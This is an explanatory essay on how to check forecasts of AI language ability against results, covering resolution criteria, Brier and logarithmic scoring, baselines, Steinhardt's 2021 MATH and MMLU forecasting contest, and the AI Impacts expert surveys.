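# How to judge whether progress in machine conversation has matched or outpaced forecasts

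## What must be settled before a forecast about machine conversation can be checked?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with a person, usually in typed messages. Today's chatbots run on language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot writes its reply by repeating that prediction, adding a word or part of a word each time. People forecast how well machines would converse long before any machine could do it passably. Armstrong and Sotala, in a study of AI predictions, begin with Alan Turing's 1950 estimate for the year 2000 and call the predictions "as confident as they are diverse". Some of the predicted dates have now passed, so anyone can compare those forecasts with the results.

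The common claim that chatbots have improved faster than expected needs evidence about conversation itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a broader claim, that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade". Part of its evidence is a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters underestimated machines' scores on a mathematics test and on an exam covering many academic subjects. A program could do well on both tests and still be poor at conversation.

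Nobody can check the claim "chatbots have improved faster than expected" as it stands. A checker must first specify whose forecast to use, which measure of improvement, the date by which the improvement was expected, and the baseline for comparison.

### Forecaster, measure, date and baseline

The choice of forecaster alone can reverse the verdict. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is one writer's scoring, and it covers AI as a whole rather than machine conversation specifically. Todd counts his own March 2025 forecast among those that were too slow.

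A superforecaster is a generalist forecaster with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that recent studies often use the term for the pooled predictions of a group of experts, and that it does not mean a prophet. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* notes that most forecasts there looked one to six months ahead, so a superforecaster who predicts chatbots five years out is working well beyond the range that earned them their reputation.

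A forecast also needs an agreed measure. Many forecasts about language ability are about scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best scores come so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates models. A five-year forecast can easily outlast the benchmark it relies on. Some forecasts concern consequences instead, and scores can improve without the predicted consequences following. The commentary *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* credits those who predicted rapid improvement with being right, but points to the apparent absence of the growth and job losses that others had predicted.

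A forecast must have a deadline, because without one it can never fail. The date it was made also matters, because someone writing in 2025 had seen chatbots that nobody had seen in 2016. Finally, the forecast must define which day counts as the day of success. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question on a public forecasting site, uses the day the system is first publicly described, which may come months after it first worked.

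A check also needs a baseline to compare results with, which may be an earlier forecast, an extended trend, an older system or a human. Without one, a good record may only show that the questions were easy. Open Philanthropy gives the example of predicting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years' time. A fairer check compares the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as a straight line through past data or a basic poll. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used random guessing, the "dart-throwing chimp", in his studies of political experts. His questions had fixed lists of answers, so he could work out how often chance alone would be right, which is rarely possible with old forecasts about technology.

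### Level, speed and acceleration

People use "faster than expected" for three different claims: that machines reached some score earlier than forecast (level), that the score is rising quickly (speed), and that it is rising more quickly than it used to (acceleration). A small invented example can show how one of these claims can be true while another is false.

Suppose the best chatbot scored 40 out of 100 on a conversation test in 2022, and a forecaster at the time expected the top score to rise six points a year. Here are two ways the scores might have changed after that.

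| Year | Forecast made in 2022 | Steady history | Gain | Slowing history | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 40 | – | 40 | – |
| 2023 | 46 | 52 | 12 | 56 | 16 |
| 2024 | 52 | 64 | 12 | 68 | 12 |
| 2025 | 58 | 76 | 12 | 76 | 8 |

In the steady history, chatbots reach 76 points in 2025, three years before the 2028 date the forecaster expected at six points a year. The claim about level is therefore true, but the claim about acceleration is false because the gain is 12 points every year. In the slowing history, the yearly gains shrink and the forecast is still three years off. The forecaster's rate was too low from the start, so the gap grew without any acceleration. Whether 12 points a year is "fast" depends on the baseline. It is twice the forecast rate, but it would be a slowdown if scores had been rising by 20 points a year before 2022.

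Real progress has also gone the other way, speeding up and still disappointing. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought there were fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours at 50% success by that August. Models fell short of it. Yet the horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, against about 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. (Greenblatt was writing about software work, not conversation.)

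A claim that progress is accelerating also needs a starting date. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. With data to late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. It has also found that the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. The two findings are compatible because progress sped up in 2024 and then held its new pace. Whether progress is found to be accelerating therefore depends on the starting year.

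A one-time jump in performance is different from a faster pace of progress. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), two straight lines best predicted later results on three of four measures, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved faster. If they had only started higher, forecasts would have looked too low for years even though the pace had not changed. The three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Answers in open-ended conversation are harder to check, and Epoch AI warns that such tasks may not have had the same speed-up.

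### Four kinds of evidence about conversation

A measure of conversation can come from four kinds of evidence. Scores on fixed tasks measure how often a model's answers satisfy a scoring rule, but usually omit the give and take of a long exchange. Tests of passing for human measure whether judges can tell the machine from a person, but not whether its replies are true or useful. Users' votes between two chatbots' answers measure which answer people prefer when they read it, but not what happens when they act on it. Results for people who rely on chatbots measure whether they reach the right decision or solve their problem, but not how much of the outcome was due to the chatbot and how much to the user.

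An improvement on one of these can be a step back on another. The forum post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* relays an example from Steve Worswick, who built the prize-winning chatbot Mitsuku. A machine that gives the exact figure when asked for the population of Norway has answered well, but it has also shown that it isn't human, because most people would say they had no idea.

The units also differ. *General capability* points out that a small gain in a benchmark score can reflect a very large gain in ability or almost none. A rating computed from head-to-head contests has a definite meaning, but it only gives the chance of beating the other contestants. Being right about one kind of evidence therefore doesn't show that a forecaster was right about the others.

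### Resolution criteria

The forecast "machines will hold a normal conversation by 2025" can't be checked as written because it lacks a resolution criterion, a rule written in advance that decides whether a forecast came true. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test that they credit to Tetlock: if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future, could she state definitively whether the event happened? A clairvoyant who had read every chat of 2025 would still have to ask what "normal" meant, how long the conversation had to last, whether one success was enough, and whether "by 2025" included December of that year. Old forecasts often have the same problem. Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 forecast of "high-IQ machines" by 2000, and asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count.

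Here are two ways to make the forecast about conversation precise.

- **The five-minute form.** By 31 December 2025, researchers will publish an experiment in which at least 100 judges each chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once, and the judges pick the machine as the human in at least half of the rounds.
- **The two-hour form.** By 31 December 2025, a machine will pass under the rules that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor agreed for a bet.

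The bet runs to the end of 2029, and *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out its rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, for two hours each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans.

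Both forms are fair readings of the vague sentence, and one could come true without the other. A machine may keep up small talk with a stranger for five minutes but be found out in the second hour by a judge who knows where machines go wrong. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* stresses that a questioner who finds one weak point can concentrate on it. The two-hour form could also fail because nobody stages the test, even if a capable machine exists in 2025. Under the rules of the bet, whoever calls for a session before the final one in 2029 must find the money for it.

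Forecasters treat such tests as different events. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asked Metaculus users about the bet, and by October 2025 they gave the machine an 85% chance. For a "long, informed, adversarial" test on the same site, their median date was May 2029, with a one-in-four chance of a date later than October 2033. That implies a 50% to 75% chance by the end of 2029, at least ten points lower than for the bet, though a newspaper would probably report both as the same milestone.

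A precise rule can also become unusable if the source it relies on disappears. An early version of the Metaculus question on artificial general intelligence required a machine to pass the type of test that would win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest. In the finals, each judge had 25 minutes per round with one human and one machine, and a machine had to fool half the judges to win silver. The contest was last held in 2019, in a different format without judges. Metaculus resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) as "Ambiguous", presumably because there was no longer a contest to award one. For this reason, Metaculus advises question writers to name a fallback.

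Even careful rules leave some things to judgement. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer must pass. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one in the middle, has to settle such details. Ordinary words can also need interpretation. Rethink Priorities describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat that needed an arbiter near the end of 2021 because it was unclear what "regularly sell" and "restaurant" meant.

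The data needed to check a forecast must also be available. In November 2026 METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic, going by scores on well-specified tests, was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. This claim has a measure and a baseline. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

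### "Ahead of", "on" and "behind" forecast

Along with their best guess, careful forecasters give a credible interval, a range that they think has a stated probability, such as 90%, of containing the result. A result is *ahead of* forecast if it is better than every value in the interval, or if a milestone arrives before the earliest date. It is *on* forecast if it falls inside the interval. It is *behind* forecast if it is worse than every value in the interval, or if the latest date passes without the milestone.

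Suppose the invented forecaster of 2022 had predicted 58 points for 2025, with a 90% interval from 48 to 70. A score of 76 would be ahead of forecast, 45 would be behind, and 66 would be on forecast, though above the best guess. With an interval from 10 to 95, all three scores would count as on forecast and the result would be uninformative, so the verdict should state the interval's width.

Many forecasters gave only a single number or date. For those forecasts, "ahead" can mean only that the result was better or came sooner, and "behind" that it was worse or came later, and either word has to be given with the size of the gap. A probability on its own fits none of the three terms. If someone gave an event a 30% chance and it happened, the forecaster may have judged poorly, or the event may have been one of the three in ten that such a forecast expects to happen. Telling which requires a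 scoring rule and many more forecasts.

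## How is a forecast scored once the result is known?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, launched a contest to forecast AI progress on four benchmarks. Entrants predicted the best score anyone would have reported on each by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses this contest as part of its evidence that AI has repeatedly surprised experts. The contest is also a good case for learning how to score a forecast, because entrants gave probabilities and Steinhardt's group wrote the rules in advance.

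### The contest and its results

Two of the four benchmarks test language models and two test vision, but none tests conversation. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. A model can write out its working, but it is scored only on whether its final answer exactly matches the correct one. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level, on which guessing scores about 25%. For vision, Something Something v2 requires a program to recognise what is happening in a video, and adversarial CIFAR-10 requires it to recognise pictures altered slightly to fool it.

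MATH looked very hard in 2021, when the best published score was 6.9%. Its creators had found that accuracy rose only slowly as models grew, and at least one person told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond any model. Computer-science students who tried it scored between 40% and 90%, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*. (They had an hour for 20 problems and did the calculations by hand, so time may have cost them marks.)

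Steinhardt's group recruited the 60 to 70 entrants through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The prize money was $5,000 per benchmark over the four years, or about $20 per person for each benchmark and deadline, which may have been too little to motivate much effort. Entrants assigned probabilities to the possible scores, but on some questions Hypermind's interface limited how widely they could spread them, so entrants who were very unsure had to overstate their confidence. One participant later recalled that the site plotted the current score, and suspected that this pulled uninformed entrants' estimates down.

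Here are the combined forecasts for June 2022 and the results, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error in points | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 | +37.6 | result outside |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 | +10.4 | result outside |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0 | 75.3 | +2.3 | result inside |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4 | 66.6 | −3.8 | result inside |

The MATH result came from Minerva, a general language model that Google trained further on mathematical web pages and research papers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Minerva solved problems step by step. The largest version generated 64 solutions to each problem and gave the most common final answer. With one attempt per problem it scored 33.6%, still far above the forecast. DeepMind's Chinchilla, from March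 2022, held the MMLU record.

### Four ways to score the same forecast

The simplest score is the error in points, which is the result minus the forecast. It is easy to read but hard to combine across tests. The average error over the four benchmarks is 11.6 points, but MATH alone contributes 9.4 of them, so "12 points better than expected" would mostly describe one test. Points also aren't equivalent across tests, since guessing earns about 25 points on MMLU and almost none on MATH.

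A second method is to measure how much earlier the result came than forecast. The entrants' central forecasts for MATH were 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. A straight line between the last two reaches the actual score of 50.3% near the end of May 2025, so the result came about two years and eleven months early. Years are easier to compare across tests than points, but the lead in years depends on how steep the forecast was. If the entrants had expected a rise of only two points a year, a miss of four points would have counted as two years. The 52% forecast had also seemed bold when it was made. Planned Obsolescence quotes Steinhardt as saying in 2021 that he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have included 50% by 2025.

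The third method checks whether the result fell inside the forecasters' 90% credible interval. MATH and MMLU were both above it, so both were ahead of forecast. The two vision results were inside it, so they were on forecast, even though the adversarial CIFAR-10 result was below the central forecast. This method doesn't measure how far outside the interval a result falls. A MATH score just above the interval would have counted the same as the actual 50.3%, even though the forecasters had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely.

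The limit on wide distributions could explain the MMLU miss better than the MATH miss. One experienced entrant later estimated a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his interval. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile, the score he gave only a 5% chance of being exceeded. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the top MATH score in 2026, and the group used a tool without the limit. The 2022 result was already near the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

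The fourth method is a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they state the probabilities they believe. The two most common are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Let *p* be the probability the forecaster gave an event, and let *x* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

- Brier score = (*p* − *x*)². Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.
- Logarithmic score = ln(*p*) if the event happened, and ln(1 − *p*) if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and there is no limit to how negative the score can get.

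The scorer averages the Brier scores over many questions. Some sites add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the score. Suppose four forecasters had given different probabilities that the MATH record would pass 20% by June 2022.

| Probability given | Brier, if it passes | Logarithmic, if it passes | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
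| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 2% | 0.96 | −3.91 | 0.0004 | −0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 | 0.000001 | −0.001 |

It did pass, so the forecaster who gave that outcome a 2% chance and the one who gave it 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score, but the second gets a much worse logarithmic score. Which rule is better depends on how much the scorer cares about events that a forecaster called nearly impossible.

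Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². The slope of that expression with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest when *p* = *q*. The plain distance between *p* and *x* lacks this property. Someone who believes the chance is 10% can expect a distance of 0.18 from reporting 10% but only 0.10 from reporting zero, so a contest scored by distance would reward exaggeration.

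Steinhardt's entrants gave whole distributions rather than single probabilities. The logarithmic score for a distribution is the logarithm of its height at the actual result, so forecasters do well if they put a lot of probability close to what happened. For example, two invented forecasts for MATH might both be bell curves centred on 12.7%, with standard deviations of 4 and 8 points. If the result had been 13%, they would have scored −2.3 and −3.0, so the narrower curve would have done slightly better. At the actual result of 50.3%, they score −46.5 and −14.0. An interface that forces people to submit the narrower curve can therefore greatly lower their scores without changing what they believe.

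### Skill against simple baselines

All of these scores still need a baseline, because anyone can score well on easy questions. ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and machine forecasters, began by ranking them on plain Brier scores, but *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that this ranking is unreliable when forecasters answer different questions. Metaculus' peer score avoids part of this problem. *Forecasting AI Forecasting* describes it as the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question. Forecasters can still look better than they are by choosing which questions to answer. *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* reports a Brier score of 0.23 against a median of 0.301 for other forecasters, but notes that the gap is somewhat inflated because its author sometimes picked questions on which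 the crowd looked very wrong.

A simple formula compares a forecast with a baseline:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that only matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. The same formula works with average Brier scores in place of errors. Two simple baselines are the no-change forecast, which predicts that a quantity will stay at its present value, and trend extrapolation, which predicts that it will keep changing at its past rate.

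The contest's most famous failure, the MATH forecast, still has positive skill against a no-change forecast. That forecast would have been 6.9%, which is 43.4 points off. The entrants missed by 37.6 points, so their skill was 0.13. On MMLU, their skill depends on which earlier model is the starting point. Steinhardt (2022), *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, lists three candidates: 43.9% for GPT-3 with a few worked examples, 48.9% for a model called UnifiedQA, and 53.9% for a version of GPT-3 with extra training. The entrants' skill is 0.56 against the first, 0.44 against the second and 0.24 against the third. They predicted that scores would rise but underestimated by how much.

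Forecasters could hardly extrapolate trends in 2021. MATH had only one published record, too few to show a trend. On MMLU, GPT-3's 43.9% and UnifiedQA's 48.9% are about two and a half months apart on Steinhardt's list. A line through those two scores would have reached roughly 90% by June 2022, more than 20 points too high.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the second deadline, June 2023, of 73% on MATH and 82% on MMLU. He calculated that the MATH record had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, which would take it to 85.1%. He expected slower progress, because benchmarks often show a huge early gain and smaller ones afterwards. At 60% of the old pace, MATH would reach 71%. For MMLU he estimated a past rate of 1.2 points a month, which gives 81.9% if the line starts from Chinchilla's score. The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU.

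| Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023 | His error | No-change error | Trend error | Skill against no change | Skill against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3.4 | 19.3 | 15.5 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| MMLU | 4.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.02 |

Both forecasts look skilful compared with a no-change forecast, but only the MATH forecast looks skilful compared with a trend line. On MMLU, Steinhardt discussed the question with his research group for an hour and reached about the same answer as the trend line. The choice of starting point matters here too. Minerva was much better than Chinchilla at the scientific subjects, and Steinhardt calculated that combining the two would already score 74.2%. A trend line from that figure reaches 88.6%, which is half as far from the result as his forecast.

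### How much one day mattered

Minerva was released almost exactly at the first deadline, 30 June 2022. Planned Obsolescence dates the paper to 29 June. Google's announcement, *Minerva* (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2022), is dated 30 June, and Steinhardt also remembered the release as falling on the deadline. The accounts may refer to different documents. The contest's rules accepted either a paper or a company's official announcement, so the result counted on either date.

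If Google had waited until the following week to publish, the best published score on 30 June would still have been 6.9%. The error on MATH would have been −5.8 points instead of +37.6, and a write-up of the contest would have reported slower progress in mathematics than expected. Results would have beaten the forecasts on two benchmarks and fallen short on two, even though the models would have been just as capable. Lewkowycz and colleagues, whose paper set the new record, also tested an OpenAI model that was already open to the public. It scored 19.1% on MATH, the best evidence that the old record was out of date, but nobody else had published such a score.

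A week's delay would have barely changed the lead in time, shortening it by one week out of almost three years. The reversed verdict would also have lasted no later than the next deadline, when the record stood at 69.6% and the 2021 forecast was 21%. A contest with several deadlines is less vulnerable to this kind of accident than a single question.

Rules about what counts can matter as much as dates. The paper that set the 2023 MATH record also had a method for choosing the best of many solutions, which added about ten points. Steinhardt (2023) explains in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that this result didn't qualify because its training had used data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, the record would have been near 80%, and his forecast of 73% would have been too low instead of too high. Readers of the same post argued over a score of 84.3%, published after the deadline, from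 a version of GPT-4 that could run code. One side saw nothing in the question's text that ruled it out. The other replied that the questions assumed no calculator, and that a program with one can try a thousand possible answers to some competition problems.

### Surprises that share a cause

Two of the four results fell outside their 90% intervals, but this is weaker evidence of poor forecasting if the results are correlated. Well-calibrated forecasters' 90% intervals contain the result about 90% of the time, so if the four results were independent, the chance of two or more misses would be about 5%. If MATH and MMLU always missed together, the chance would be about 11%, because a miss on one would guarantee a miss on the other. The second of those misses would then add no evidence against the forecasters.

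Minerva is the clearest example of one advance producing several surprises. In a single paper, Lewkowycz and colleagues raised the best published score from 6.9% to 50.3% on MATH, from 54.9% to 75.0% on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and from 74.4% to 78.5% on GSM8k, a set of school word problems. All three gains came from the same training data and voting method, so they are not three separate confirmations that AI was moving faster than expected.

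The two misses in the 2022 contest were only partly independent. Minerva and Chinchilla were different models from different teams, but both were large language models, and the same crowd had forecast both benchmarks, so a general underestimate of language models would have produced both errors. The results at the 2023 deadline were more closely linked. GPT-4 set the MMLU record, and a version of GPT-4 with further training set the MATH record, so a forecaster who had failed to foresee GPT-4 would probably have got both questions wrong.

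One missed interval is not enough to judge calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster misses one 90% interval in ten. Over 20 independent questions, that forecaster would miss two on average, and would miss five or more about 4% of the time. Even an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, published in July 2021, found only weak and inconclusive evidence that the forecasts leaned towards faster progress. The calibration record in the personal retrospective with the Brier score of 0.23 is based on 964 forecasts, but these cover only 139 questions.

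The size of a miss matters as well as the number of misses. The crowd had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, and the result was 50.3%. That is strong evidence that the crowd misunderstood MATH, but weaker evidence about how the same people would do on other subjects. Hypermind's second round slightly strengthens the case against its crowd. In Steinhardt's 2023 review, the MATH result fell within the range of the crowd's new forecasts, but the MMLU result was again far above the forecast range. The crowd's central forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt thought could be reached just by combining two existing models. His own forecasts did better, with the MATH result at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, though he noted that this was a sample of two.

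### MATH and MMLU after the contest

Both benchmarks are now too easy to separate the best models. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, close to the estimated 89.8% that experts would score in their own subjects. By 2025, the leading models had passed 97% on MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems from MATH. The entrants had forecast 52% on the full set for that year. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measured about 85% on the same subset for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The Minerva model that broke the record in 2022 had 540 billion. Because no score can exceed 100%, the old forecasts' error in percentage points has almost stopped growing, no matter how much the models improve.

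## How have forecasts of language ability fared since 2016?

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed AI researchers to ask when machines would manage 32 specific tasks, and 352 people answered. Some tasks involved games or robots, and others involved language, such as translating a text or writing a school essay. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and December 2024, so readers can now compare eight years of researchers' expectations with what language models went on to do.

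### Researchers' dates for eight language tasks

AI Impacts asked for the years by which each task would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The table gives the median year for a 50% chance. The last column shows when a machine first did each task, according to the essayist Alexander in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He graded the list in 2023, so a machine may since have done the tasks marked "not by 2023".

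| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | First done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Handle phone banking as well as a human | 2022 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Beat an expert at factual questions that a web search would settle | 2021 | mid-2026 | 2022 |
| Beat an expert at open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
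| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |

The 2016 panel's forecasts look well balanced across all 32 tasks. By Alexander's count, the panel placed six tasks too early and six too late. Its forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.21 when judged against what machines had done by February 2023, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The score would have been 0.26 if the panel had expected every wait to be 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if it had divided every wait by 1.5.

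But the balance comes from errors in opposite directions. Machines wrote simple Python, answered open-ended questions and explained game moves four or five years earlier than the panel expected. The panel also expected machines to beat the best humans at StarCraft and Angry Birds, and match them at folding laundry, by the end of 2021, but by Alexander's grading they still couldn't do any of the three. A group can be unbiased about AI in general and still underestimate machines that work with text.

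The record is uneven even within language. Of the eight tasks, four were achieved earlier than forecast, the essay on time, and easy factual questions a year late. Translation was due in the year of the grading, and phone banking was already overdue. Phone banking is the only one of the eight that consists of a conversation, with a customer who may leave things out or change their mind. ChatGPT accounts for all four tasks dated 2022, so they are not four separate pieces of evidence about the panel.

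The second survey's forecasts were much less accurate. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ran from June to August of that year and asked almost identical questions. It again went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and about 740 responded. By Alexander's grading, machines did nine of the 32 tasks earlier than the panel's median dates, and none on time or late. For eight of those nine, the panel had given less than a 10% chance that machines would succeed so early.

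Machines had already done three of the nine tasks by the time of the survey. The panel's date for writing simple Python was 2025, but Alexander dates that achievement to 2021. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a task that a machine had already done. But ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and, according to the judges, did five other tasks, which no machine had done while the survey was open. The panel had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

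Alexander's explanation starts from the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always seem to put very powerful AI about 30 years away. People with no real model of a problem may guess a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five to ten for something of middling difficulty. That habit would have produced good forecasts in 2016, when several middling tasks happened to be about six years off, but bad ones in 2022, when the same tasks were months away or already done.

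The two surveys partly support Alexander. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median task moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had kept predicting each task the same number of years ahead, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates. The date for answering questions with no definite answer moved the full six years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel's exactly correct forecast for the school essay was partly luck.

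### Disputes over whether a machine had done the task

A grader has to decide what each task requires and when it became feasible, and AI Impacts' definition of "feasible" makes the dating harder. A task is feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to, so the first public demonstration gives only the latest possible date. A lab that showed a good machine-written essay in early 2023 must already have been within a year of producing one in 2022, so a strict grader could call the essay a year ahead of the 2016 forecast. Tasks that nobody attempts are also hard to grade, because they may be feasible without ever being demonstrated. Angry Birds, for example, may have stayed unbeaten because no leading lab chose to work on it.

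The essay also had to be good enough for high marks. In early 2023 a history teacher gave two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or lower. The people then grading the list counted the milestone as met only after Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced better work.

The argument over the Python task was about whether training data counted. The task allowed the program only a description of what counts as a sorted list and some examples of sorting. OpenAI's code-writing model Codex was trained on public code, which includes plenty of sorting routines. Codex passes if the restriction covers only what the program is given with the task, but not if it also covers training data.

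There is no agreed date for when machines matched a fluent amateur at translation. Among bilingual people who compared themselves with the software in early 2023, some thought they were better, while another found the machine usually better between English and Italian, except on idioms. The standard is loose, and the result depends on the amateur, the languages and the text. Alexander's tables are inconsistent about a related task, transcribing speech in a variety of accents. He dates it to 2022 in one place and marks it as not yet done in another.

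The 2022 panel made some of its largest errors on the question-answering tasks, which graders argued about less. So a stricter reading of the Python or essay task would change the 2016 panel's record more than it would improve the 2022 panel's.

### How the wording of a question moves the date

AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do so in every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close.

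*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023, and gives recalculated figures for the second. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, summarises the fourth survey's results, which came out in September 2026. The dates below are those by which each panel gave a 50% chance.

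| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to several differences between the questions. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, people asked about occupations considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give a later date. Some may also have pictured physical work, or employers replacing their staff, although the question was only about feasibility.

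A smaller change of wording also has a large effect. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked to name the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away. Those asked for the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years put the 50% point 34 years away. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves from both versions to get the single date of 2047. The 17-year gap between the two versions is larger than the 13 years by which the forecast moved between the second and third surveys, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

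Nobody can score these dates yet, and the wording effect is a good reason not to rely much on any one of them. Comparing rounds is safer because each used almost the same wording. The date by which machines were expected to do every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, but by 18 years between 2022 and December 2024. Forecasts for specific tasks also changed direction. From 2022 to 2023, 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier, whereas someone who always answered "five years" would have moved every date one year later.

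The researchers had clearly changed their minds, though this doesn't show that their new dates are any better. The group surveyed also changed, because the 2023 survey went to authors from six publication venues instead of two. But Grace and colleagues found that the NeurIPS and ICML authors in that group held views very similar to everyone else's. Only 10% of those invited to the 2024 survey replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names.

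### The tournament of 2022

Other forecasters also recorded their probabilities in 2022, during the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October. To encourage good explanations, the institute rewarded arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

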